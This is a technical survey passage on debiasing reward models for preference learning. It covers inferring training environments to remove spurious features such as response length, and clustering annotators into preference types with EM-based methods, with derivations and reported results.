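Invariant learning looks for a predictor that is optimal in every environment at once. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 80% of the pairs in one environment and 55% in another, but choose the more accurate response in 75% of the pairs in both. The best reward based on length alone differs between the environments, while the best reward based on accuracy alone is the same, so the requirement rules out length. A representation $\Phi(x)$ is invariant if $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2]$ for every value $h$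 and every two environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced in 2019, approximates this by multiplying the model's output by a number $w$ fixed at 1 and penalizing the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. A nonzero gradient means that rescaling the output would lower the loss in that environment, so the model isn't optimal there. The approach works only if the strength of the link between the spurious feature and the label varies across environments, which is why *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds training environments with links of deliberately different strengths. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that training is also limited to some of the possible environments, with finitely many examples of each.

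### The steps of EIIL

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, is meant for data that comes without environments. It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1. The probability for environment 2 is $1-q_i$.
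3. Adjust these numbers to make the frozen model violate invariance as badly as possible.
4. Draw an environment for each example from its probability, then train a new model from scratch on the result, with either IRM or group-robust training.

Step 3 uses the IRM penalty. With $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$ after multiplying the model's output by $w$, the soft loss of environment $e$ and the quantity to maximize are

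$$\tilde R^e(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell_i(w), \qquad \sum_{e} \left|\frac{d\tilde R^e}{dw}\right|_{w=1}.$$

Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes the ideal case, in which the reference model relies only on a spurious feature $z$ and not on a valid feature $v$. The split that most violates invariance then puts every example whose label agrees with $z$ in one environment and the rest in the other. Among examples with $z=1$, the label is always 1 in the first environment and always 0 in the second, which is the largest possible difference. A model that does not use $z$ avoids this violation. The proposition does not cover a reference model that uses both features.

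The main experiments gave these accuracies:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Training with environment or group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic comments | Worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Census income | Test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

In the coloured-digit dataset, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. EIIL did slightly better than IRM trained on the dataset's own environments. Given the colour, the expected label differs by only 0.1 between those environments, compared with 1 for the ideal split.

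### The split for preference pairs

Replace the classifier with a frozen reward model that gives a pair the margin $m$. Multiplying the reward by $w$ multiplies the margin by $w$, so the Bradley-Terry loss is $\ell(w) = -\log\sigma(wm)$. Its derivative is $-m\,\sigma(-wm)$, and at $w=1$ each pair contributes

$$g = -m\,\sigma(-m).$$

Since $\sigma(-m)$ is always positive, $g$ is negative for pairs the reference ranks correctly and positive for pairs it ranks wrongly. A margin of 2 gives $g \approx -0.24$, and a margin of −2 gives $g \approx 1.76$.

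Let $A$ be the sum of $g$ over the wrongly ranked pairs and $B$ the sum of $|g|$ over the correctly ranked ones, each divided by $N$. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients of the two environments. A pair's two probabilities add up to 1, so $G_1 + G_2 = A - B$ for every assignment, and $G_1$ can lie anywhere between $-B$ and $A$. If the penalty squares the gradients, as IRM's often does, the quantity to maximize is

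$$G_1^2 + (A - B - G_1)^2 .$$

This is a convex function of $G_1$, so its maximum is at an end of the range. At both ends, one environment holds all the wrongly ranked pairs and the other holds all the correctly ranked ones, for a total of $A^2 + B^2$. Putting every pair in a single environment gives $(A-B)^2$, which is smaller by $2AB$. Adding absolute values instead of squares gives the same split, because the total reaches its maximum of $A+B$ only when positive and negative gradients don't cancel within an environment.

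EIIL's two environments are therefore the error set and the rest of the data. Creager and colleagues also found this in practice on the toxic comments, where a faster version of the method split the data exactly into the reference's errors and non-errors. The derivation relies on dividing each environment's loss by $N$, the size of the whole dataset. If the loss were divided by the environment's own size instead, a tiny environment holding a few badly misranked pairs could score highest.

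### What the second stage makes of the split

The worked example from the discussion of upweighting had 10,000 pairs, with the longer response better in 7,000 and a random 10% of labels wrong. A reference model that uses only length separates the 6,600 pairs where the annotator chose the longer response from the 3,400 where they chose the shorter one. These two environments are the ideal split of Proposition 1, with length predicting the label perfectly in each but in opposite directions.

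The relationship between quality and the label also changes across the split. The better response is the preferred one in 6,300 of the 6,600 pairs (95%) in the first environment, but in only 2,700 of the 3,400 (79%) in the second. The best margin for a reward based on quality alone is 3.04 in the first environment and 1.35 in the second, so IRM would penalize that reward too, though less than one based on length.

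The coloured digits avoid this problem because each colour was chosen based on the recorded label, whether or not that label was right. Wrong labels therefore make up 25% of both environments after the ideal split. In the preference example, length is correlated with actual quality, so the wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs where the shorter response won. EIIL's best result comes from the coloured digits, and preference data may not have their even spread of wrong labels.

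Group-robust training, which Creager and colleagues used on Waterbirds and the toxic comments, doesn't require any feature to be invariant. In the example, it would shift weight towards the 3,400 pairs until both environments had the same average loss, about 0.36. For a reward model that can use both quality and length, the losses are equal when a pair in the smaller environment counts about 2.3 times as much as a pair in the larger one. This method doesn't need a hand-picked upweighting factor, but 2.3 is more than the 1.9 that balances the two sets, so the reward model ends up with a penalty of 0.85 on length.

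### When the reference has learned quality too

A reward model trained in the ordinary way learns something about quality as well as length. The table shows how the same 10,000 pairs divide under three references. The middle reference ranks a random half of the pairs by length and the other half by quality.

| What the reference ranks by | Pairs it gets wrong | Longer response chosen, among right / wrong pairs | Label favours the better response, among right / wrong pairs |
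|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3,400 | 100% / 0% | 95% / 79% |
| Length and quality, half each | 2,200 | 83% / 7% | 98% / 61% |
| Quality | 1,000 | 70% / 30% | 100% / 0% |

As the reference model learns more about quality, its two environments differ less in length and more in how many labels are wrong. In the last row, quality is less stable than length, so an invariant learner would be more likely to drop quality.

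Creager and colleagues observed this failure on the coloured digits. They varied the share of wrong labels, which determines whether an ordinary model learns colour or shape. When more than 20% of labels were wrong, the reference learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. When less than 10% were wrong, the reference learned shape, so ordinary training did well and EIIL did badly. A hand-coded reference that used only colour worked whatever the share of wrong labels. On Waterbirds, partly trained references worked best, which suggests that stopping early matters as much here as it does for upweighting.

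Choosing when to stop training requires validation data with group labels. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that without these labels, EIIL's worst-group accuracy falls from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on celebrity faces. Both results are worse than those of ordinary training without the labels, which gets 66.4% and 54.3%.

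XRM removes the need for group labels by making the reference models more biased. It trains two networks on random halves of the data and checks each network's errors on the half it has not seen. During training, it also replaces some labels with the other network's confident mistakes. In a two-class task, a mistaken prediction with confidence $p$ replaces the label with probability $2p-1$. For a preference pair with a held-out margin of −2, the label would be swapped 76% of the time. The experimenters choose the settings that replace the most labels. Group-robust training on the resulting environments reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on the face dataset, about the same as with human group labels.

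Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, try to make the results depend less on the choice of starting model. Their network has several output heads, and each example goes to the head that predicts it best. One extra loss term discourages splits that follow the label alone. Another discourages splits in which the current invariant model does better in one environment than in another, so it would penalize the gap between 95% and 79% in the first row of the table.

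### Why the pairs alone cannot settle it

All these methods assume that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their counterexample has two binary features, which can stand for which response is more accurate and which is longer. The table gives the share of pairs in which each feature points to the chosen response.

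| Process | Feature | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge accuracy | Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Length | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Annotators judge length | Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Length | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Within each source, the two features match the label independently of each other. In the pooled data of both processes, both features point to the chosen response in 63.75% of pairs, only accuracy in 11.25%, only length in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The two datasets are identical, but an invariant learner should drop length in the first and accuracy in the second. Comparing the columns shows which feature to drop when the sources are labelled, but more pairs would not help without source labels. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, some other process produces the same data with different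 invariant features.

They then built a version of the coloured digits in which colour determines the label and shape is spurious. EIIL scored 67.2% in their tests on the usual version but 17.8% on this one, where ordinary training scored 80.1%. IRM with the true environments scored 66.4% on the usual version and 84.7% on the new one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of the coloured digits. XRM beat ordinary training on both versions where shape was the valid feature (71% against 37%, and 82% against 67%) but did worse on both versions where colour was (40% against 75%, and 57% against 85%). The pairs in a preference dataset don't show which situation applies.

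*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample from graph classification, in which each graph has an invariant part and a spurious part. The invariant part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are mixed equally, each part disagrees 20% of the time. Swapping the roles of the two parts gives a different pair of environments but exactly the same pooled data, so it is impossible to tell from that data alone which part is invariant. A rule such as "drop the stronger feature" would give an answer, right or wrong, in the accuracy and length example. It gives no answer here because the two features are equally strong.

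Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the same part has the stronger link to the label in every environment. Contrary to what they say, this assumption alone does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, because length has the stronger link in both sources of both processes. Something else has to indicate whether the stronger feature is spurious, and in their method this comes from an assistant model, which must be sensitive to the spurious part. The method then splits the graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly, so it too depends on having a suitably biased model.

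### Using auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues propose inferring environments from an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as its date or location. Their method learns a function that maps $Z$ to environments and chooses the function that makes unstable features most costly. Two conditions on $Z$ are necessary and, under some further assumptions, sufficient for finding the invariant features:

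- Once the invariant features are known, the environment adds no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes its link to the label.

The first condition rules out any assignment computed from the label, as well as giving each example its own freely chosen assignment, as EIIL does. In the worked example, even when quality is known, being in the error set changes the chance that the label favours the better response.

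In one simulation, a spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while a valid feature matched it 90% of the time throughout. Worst-case test accuracy was 57.3% with ordinary training, 16.8% with EIIL and 85.4% with environments inferred from the date, close to the 85.5% that IRM reached with the true split. Adding informative variables also helped. In a task of detecting smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, using one annotated attribute gave no improvement over ordinary training's 47.6%, but using seven raised the figure to 67.3%.

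Preference datasets offer at least three candidates for $Z$: the prompt source, the collection date and the models that generated the responses. Each could satisfy the second condition, since the length and formatting of responses vary with all three. The first condition is harder to meet, because $Z$ must not directly affect the label or depend on it.

- **Prompt source.** This is suitable if the same kind of annotators judged all the prompts by the same instructions. When developers merge datasets, the source often determines who judged and by what rules, so it affects the label directly.
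- **Collection date.** Response models change over time, which is useful variation. A revision of the annotators' instructions during the same period would break the first condition.
- **Response model.** The unordered pair of models behind the two responses is usable if annotators did not see their names. The name of the model behind the chosen response is not, because it depends on the label.

Violations in real data can be mild. In Lin and colleagues' test on satellite images, climate variables partly predicted the label, but using them as $Z$ still gave 62.5% accuracy in a new region, compared with 66.1% using location and 58.3% with ordinary training. Checking the first condition from the data requires already knowing the invariant features, so the choice of $Z$ depends on knowledge of how the dataset was created.

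Valid environments must also differ in enough ways to expose every spurious feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a condition under which every spurious direction appears in some difference between environments. Two environments provide only one such difference, but preference data has several spurious features, so a two-way split may expose one and miss the others.

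Annotator IDs are another kind of auxiliary information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) shows that the features shared by all annotators' reward functions can be recovered under certain assumptions. These shared features are the bias-free ones if every annotator cares about all the bias-free features and no spurious feature influences everyone. If every annotator favored longer responses, the second condition would fail and length would be treated as bias-free. Whether IDs also reveal annotator types is a separate problem.

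### Inferred environments in preference training

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) brought the idea into RLHF, but applied it to the language model instead of the reward model. During training, a classifier splits the language model's responses into two groups whose average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible, and a penalty on the language model narrows the gap. When GPT-4 judged summaries, the full method won 34.1% of comparisons with standard training and lost 17.7%. Without the group penalty, it won 29.3% and lost 24.4%.

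The two groups turned out to be easy and hard data. Rewards rose quickly in one and slowly in the other, and the experimenters did not tie either group to a spurious feature. The reward model stayed fixed, so the method could not correct that model's biases. If a reward model favours length, prompts that call for short answers may well end up in the low-scoring group, and narrowing the reward gap between the groups would then encourage longer answers to those prompts.

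CausalDPO is closer to training on preference pairs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* for language models that recommend restaurants, films or books. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines an item's reward as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the item's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the model. It then uses these rewards in the Bradley-Terry loss.

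CausalDPO groups examples by the language model's hidden states rather than by errors. For each batch, it projects the hidden states into a smaller space and runs a clustering algorithm that sets the number of clusters from the data. It then gives every example a probability of belonging to each cluster, which falls with distance from the cluster's centre. The clusters change as the model trains. The training loss also penalizes differences between clusters in the model's output distribution.

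Zhao and colleagues tested it on three datasets whose test data differed from the training data in item popularity, time period or which items users had seen. On Yelp restaurant data, the right item was among the top ten recommendations in 1.53% of cases, compared with 1.02% for the best competing method. The figures were 0.61% compared with 0.55% on films, and 0.64% compared with 0.59% on books. The relative gains are sizeable, but the hit rates are very low. Training took about 20% longer per pass than with plain DPO.

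The evidence that the clusters are meaningful comes from plots of the learned representations, where clusters roughly followed popularity on Yelp and time period on the film data. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters matched either variable, although the datasets would have allowed it. Their main ablation removes whole training stages, so it can't show whether the inferred clusters work better than random ones.

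The results carry over to reward models only in part. The DPO loss has the same form as a reward model's, so developers could add the same clustering and penalty to reward model training. But the pairs in these experiments contrast items a user interacted with and items they did not, and the biases come from popularity and exposure, not from how someone wrote a response. The penalty could also do harm on general text, because CausalDPO pushes the outputs towards the same distribution in every environment, whereas invariance requires the same reward to predict choices equally well in each one. If the clusters of a preference dataset followed topic, the penalty would push the rewards for answers about cooking and law together even if the cooking answers were really better.

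## Clustering annotators by how they label

When a dataset has annotator IDs, evidence about each person's preferences accumulates across their choices. For example, someone who picked the shorter answer in 15 of 20 comparisons probably likes brevity. Clustering methods use such patterns to sort annotators into types, usually while fitting one reward model per type. Researchers don't have to define the types beforehand.

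### Hard and soft assignment

EM suits this problem because we could assign annotators to types if we knew each type's reward function, and could fit the reward functions if we knew the assignments.

Chakraborty and colleagues use hard EM, in which each annotator belongs entirely to one type at a time. The user fixes the number of types $K$ and supplies $K$ starting reward models. Let $D_h$ be the set of pairs that annotator $h$ labelled, and let $m_{k,i}$ be the margin that reward model $r_k$ gives pair $i$. The assignment step picks the model that best explains all of the annotator's labels together:

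$$z_h = \arg\max_{k} \sum_{i\in D_h} \log\sigma(m_{k,i}).$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability that an annotator of type $k$ would have given exactly these labels. The refitting step then trains each reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs of its own annotators:

$$r_k \leftarrow \arg\min_{r} \; -\sum_{h:\,z_h=k}\;\sum_{i\in D_h} \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

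The assignment and refitting steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. If each refit finds the best model, neither step can raise the total loss, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best clustering. It works like k-means, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving the centres, but it uses reward models instead of centres.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use soft EM instead. Their method, EM-DPO, gives every annotator a probability of belonging to each type. With $H$ annotators and $\eta_k$ for the estimated share of type $k$, the updates are

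$$\gamma_{hk} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{i\in D_h}\sigma(m_{k,i})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\eta_l \prod_{i\in D_h}\sigma(m_{l,i})}, \qquad \eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\gamma_{hk}.$$

Model $k$ then trains on all annotators' pairs, with each of annotator $h$'s pairs weighted by $\gamma_{hk}$. EM-DPO trains language models instead of reward models, so it computes the margins from the rewards that DPO defines.

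Suppose the labels so far make it 80% likely that someone belongs to the first type. Hard EM assigns all of that person's pairs to the first model, while soft EM counts each pair 0.8 times for the first model and 0.2 times for the second. When each person has many labels, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the two versions give nearly the same results. When each person has few labels, hard EM ignores the uncertainty in its assignments and can create types where none exist.

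Hard EM can split annotators into clusters even when they all have the same preferences. Suppose no annotator prefers plain or formatted answers, so each picks the formatted one half the time. If everyone judges three such pairs, hard EM can put the people who chose formatting at least twice in one cluster and the rest in another. The first cluster then chose formatting in 75% of its pairs and the second in 25%, and refitting the models to these clusters reproduces the split. With 25 pairs each, the figures would still be 58% and 42%. Soft EM is less prone to this error because its likelihood accounts for the variation that chance produces. With many annotators, it fits these data best when both clusters have the same model.

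### How many labels each annotator needs

Suppose two equally common types of annotator disagree on 30% of pairs. On those pairs, one type picks the first response with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The two types choose alike on the remaining pairs, so those labels carry no information about an annotator's type.

Each disputed label changes the odds between the types by a factor of 4 in one direction or the other, which moves the log-odds by log 4, or 1.39. The label points towards the annotator's true type 80% of the time, so each disputed label moves the log-odds towards that type by an average of 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94, which takes about 3.5 disputed labels on average, or 12 labels in all.

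The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Situation | Average movement per disputed label | Labels needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.83 | 12 |
| The types disagree on 10% of pairs | 0.83 | 35 |
| The smaller type is outnumbered 10 to 1, and the annotator belongs to it | 0.83 | 21 |
| Probabilities on disputed pairs are 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 121 |

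In the third row, an annotator is presumed to belong to the larger type unless their labels give enough evidence otherwise. Soft EM includes this presumption through $\eta_k$, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues' hard EM leaves it out. The last row matters most for subtle differences in taste, where the types have weak preferences in opposite directions.

These are averages, and some annotators' labels are less informative than others'. After 12 labels in the original case, the more probable type is correct for only 88% of annotators, and about 1 in 70 has not seen a disputed pair. Placing 95% of annotators correctly takes about 23 labels each. If annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment differed this sharply, PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per annotator would be enough to place about 93% of them correctly, and Community Alignment's median of 67 would be enough to place nearly all of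 them.

The calculation also assumes both reward functions are already known. EM has to learn them from the same labels it uses to sort annotators, and its early models may differ very little. If they predicted 0.55 and 0.45 on disputed pairs instead of 0.8 and 0.2, each disputed label would move the computed log-odds by only 0.20. After 12 labels, the average log-odds would correspond to 61% confidence.

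### Where EM starts

As published, EM-DPO starts with $K$ copies of the same language model and equal type shares. Every copy then fits every annotator's labels equally well, so each $\gamma_{hk}$ is $1/K$, all copies receive the same training, and they remain identical apart from random variation in training. The method therefore needs some initial difference between the models. Chidambaram and colleagues use an initial k-means clustering, and Chakraborty and colleagues start with reward models that they trained beforehand.

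The clustering EM finds can also depend on its starting point. If annotators differ in both the detail and the formality they prefer, a two-way split could follow either difference. Once each model has specialized in its group, moving a few annotators to the other group would only raise the loss. Chidambaram and colleagues name this sensitivity as a limitation and suggest using demographic data or a language model's judgments for the first assignment. A common precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, but here each run requires training $K$ large models.

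### Tests on simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues tested hard EM on annotators simulated by GPT-4 from prompts describing each group's preferences. Each group had 40 annotators, 30 for training and 10 held out. The researchers mixed the 60 training annotators from two groups, set $K$ to 2, and trained reward models based on Tulu2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the correct cluster. Results were similar for two other pairs of groups.

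This test was easy because the groups were the same size, the number of types was known, and a language model following a fixed instruction is likely to be more consistent than a person. It shows that the procedure works when clear types exist.

A separate experiment measured what happens without clustering. The experimenters trained a single reward model on one of the pairs of groups while varying the ratio between them, and obtained these accuracies:

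| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the damage occurs by 2:1, where accuracy for the minority is already below chance. Increasing the ratio further does not improve accuracy for the majority. The overall column is the plain average of the two groups, whatever the training ratio. On test data with the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would have been 68.9%, slightly higher than with equal groups, so a developer who tested on such data would have seen no sign of a problem.

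The clustering test used only the even split, so it does not show whether EM could recover the minority type at a 10:1 split. At that ratio, five or six of 60 annotators would belong to the smaller type, and their reward model would be trained on about a tenth of the data.

Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated their annotators, but from real opinion polls. They used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. When asked whether the army should fight drug traffickers, for instance, a simulated Mexican annotator answers "support" with probability 0.84, "oppose" with probability 0.13, and otherwise declines to answer. They recorded the sampled answer as the chosen response and a random other option as the rejected one. They created 1,500 training annotators with 32 questions each, 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35%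 from Pakistan. They also had GPT-4 write ten rephrasings of each question, and kept some wordings for testing.

| Measure | Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | Single DPO model | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| | EM-DPO | 0.85 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Accuracy | Single DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| | K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
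| | EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| | Separate models for the true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO has larger margins than the single model for all four countries, but its accuracy is higher only for Britain and Pakistan. A model can raise its average margin without ranking more pairs correctly, by becoming more confident about pairs it already gets right. EM-DPO's margins are even larger than those of models trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that their method finds structure within countries, but greater confidence would also explain the larger margins, since the two methods have similar accuracy.

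The scoring favours methods that train several models. For each country, the experimenters selected the model with the highest average margin on that country's test data, but DPO trained only one model. They did not score how annotators were assigned to clusters, so the results do not show how many annotators were grouped with others from their own country.

Even perfect assignments would have raised accuracy by only about a point here. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy is 73.0% for the single model, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% for models trained on the true countries. National differences in these data are apparently too small, or too noisy after random sampling, for separate models to help more.

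### Annotators who saw different prompts

The assignment step compares reward models on the pairs each annotator labeled. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that an annotator's prompts are independent of their type, which is true when a developer hands out prompts at random. The probability of receiving those prompts is then the same for every type, so it cancels out of $\gamma_{hk}$. The assumption fails when people choose their own prompts, or when specialists judge questions from their own field.

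EM may group annotators by the topics they judged instead of by their preferences. Suppose half the annotators judge answers about code, the other half judge answers about cooking, and all of them have the same preferences. If one starting model predicts the code labels slightly better than the other, EM assigns the annotators who judged code to it. Refitting improves that model on code, and the other model specializes in cooking. The clusters are stable and improve the fit, but they reflect no difference in preferences. More data would weaken the effect, because a single reward model could eventually learn both topics well.

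Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, try to reduce this dependence by learning a shared representation before they use any labels. ICML, a machine learning conference, lists an earlier version from 2026 as *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*. The method, PREC, learns from labels of "good" or "bad" on short stretches of a robot's movement, so it does not use preference pairs. It has two stages:

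1. Pool the movement data of all annotators, without labels, and train an encoder to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. Then freeze the encoder.
2. Give each cluster a small network that turns the encoder's output into a reward, and use EM to fit these networks and assign annotators to clusters.

The encoder is trained on data from all annotators, so a cluster's reward model can meaningfully score movements that the cluster's own annotators never judged. Wrong labels also cannot corrupt the encoder.

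The EM stage lies between hard and soft assignment. Each annotator belongs to one cluster, but the other clusters also learn a little from that person's labels. The weight of annotator $h$ in cluster $k$ is

$$\omega_{hk} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[z_h=k],\, \nu\big), \qquad 0 \le \nu < 1,$$

where the indicator is 1 for the annotator's own cluster and 0 for the others. Setting $\nu=0$ gives hard EM. The leak is meant to steady clusters that temporarily contain few people. With 30 annotators and 50 labels each, a cluster of two has 100 labels of its own. A leak of 0.1 would add the equivalent of 140 labels from everyone else. That prevents overfitting, but in a cluster that really does represent a small minority, the borrowed labels would outweigh the minority's own.

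All the annotators were scripted. Each of the 30 had personal weights on three features of movement, such as stability and keeping to a target speed, and labelled a stretch "good" if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. They labelled different stretches, 50 each. Kim and colleagues measured cluster quality with the silhouette score, which compares an annotator's distance from their own cluster with the distance from the nearest other one. It approaches 1 for well-separated clusters and is negative for annotators who are closer to another cluster. The distances used the true weights, which are available only in a simulation. These are averages over four simulated robots:

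| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| One reward network per annotator, then grouping by similar scores | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| K-means on the movements each annotator liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| K-means on average differences in the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| K-means on weights estimated from the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
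| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Unlike PREC, the two methods just above it had access to the three features that generated the labels. They nearly match PREC with two clusters but fall far behind with five. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because every competing method first estimates each person's preferences separately, from only 50 labels, and then clusters the noisy estimates. EM pools the labels of similar people while it sorts them, so the estimates and the clusters improve together. This advantage should grow with the number of clusters, since finer distinctions between people require better estimates.

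Removing the pretrained encoder hurts performance more than removing the leak. Kim and colleagues trained a robot controller for each cluster, scored the resulting movements with the annotators' own scoring rules, and averaged the scores. Across the four robots, the mean was 0.65 for the full method, 0.63 without the leak and 0.59 without the encoder. Without the encoder, the leak made no difference on average.

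### Guarantees and their price

PREC comes with a proof that each round of EM improves a well-defined objective, but not that the clusters are correct. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, bound the error of the clustering itself. Their method has the same objective as hard EM, with rewards that are linear in $d$ features shared by all annotators. Suppose each of $N$ annotators labels $N_p$ pairs. Compared with fitting everyone a personal reward function, the average log-likelihood lost per label is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

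$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{N_p}} + \sqrt{\frac{dK\log(N_p/d)}{N_p}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\mathrm{disc}_h .$$

The last term is the bias from sharing a model. For each annotator, $\mathrm{disc}_h$ is the largest gap, over all reward functions in the class, between the average log-likelihood on that annotator's labels and on the whole cluster's labels. Using more clusters generally reduces this bias but increases the first two terms, which reflect noise.

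The noise terms contain $N_p$ but not $N$, so collecting more labels from each annotator reduces them, but recruiting more annotators does not. In the bound on how good the resulting policies are, halving the noise terms requires roughly 16 times as many labels per annotator. Park and colleagues attribute this slow rate partly to their proof having to cover every possible assignment of annotators, so real performance may improve faster.

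Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, do without a fixed number of clusters. They fit a vector of feature weights $\hat\theta_h$ to each annotator's labels, together with a confidence radius $\mathrm{CI}_h$, and link two annotators only if

$$\lVert \hat\theta_h - \hat\theta_{h'} \rVert < \hat\gamma - \alpha\,(\mathrm{CI}_h + \mathrm{CI}_{h'}).$$

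Here $\hat\gamma$ is the largest difference in weights that the user will tolerate, and $\alpha \ge 1$ makes the test stricter. Each annotator's final estimate uses their own labels and those of everyone linked to them. If $\hat\gamma$ is no larger than the true gap between types, then with high probability no link joins people of different types. But a small $\hat\gamma$ leaves many similar people unlinked, so choosing it again involves a trade-off between noise and bias.

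The confidence radius accounts for annotators having seen different prompts. It depends on the feature that a person's comparisons cover least, not on the number of comparisons. Someone who judged 1,000 pairs of equally long answers has given no evidence about length, so their radius stays wide and they remain unlinked. If the developer can ask that person for more labels, an extended version of the method chooses comparisons that vary the neglected feature. When coverage is very uneven, one such comparison can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones.

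On synthetic data and the Reddit summarization data, the method came 61% closer than k-means to choosing the best responses for a given user. The proof requires far more data than most datasets contain. With five features, 40 annotators and 95% confidence, the published formula would not link any annotators who had made fewer than roughly 20,000 comparisons each, even with the tolerance set to the greatest possible difference between two people. Using the method in practice therefore requires much narrower intervals than those in the proof.

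### Tests on real annotators

The Reddit summarization data include an ID for each worker, so they offer a rare chance to test clustering on real people. Park and colleagues took the five workers with the most labels and sampled 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They compared a single reward model with two clustered ones, based on language models with 6 and 8 billion parameters. With the larger model, clustering was significantly more accurate over three runs (p < 0.006).

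So these five workers did differ in ways a reward model could learn. But splitting five people into two clusters can hardly show that the wider population falls into types, and a separate reward model for each worker also significantly outperformed the single model. The number of labels per worker was hundreds of times the median in PRISM.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) included more workers in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. Forty appeared in both the training and test data, and 21 of these took part in the reward model experiment. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to learn a reward function together with a vector of 16 numbers for each worker, then split the workers into two groups by their vectors. A single reward model for all 21 workers reached 52.1% accuracy, while the models for the two groups reached 53.2%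 and 52.7%.

Those gains are tiny, and all three models perform close to chance. A reward model this weak has barely learned what the workers have in common, so there is little reason to trust its estimates of how they differ. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they did not compare their groups with a random split of the workers, which would have shown whether the grouping mattered.

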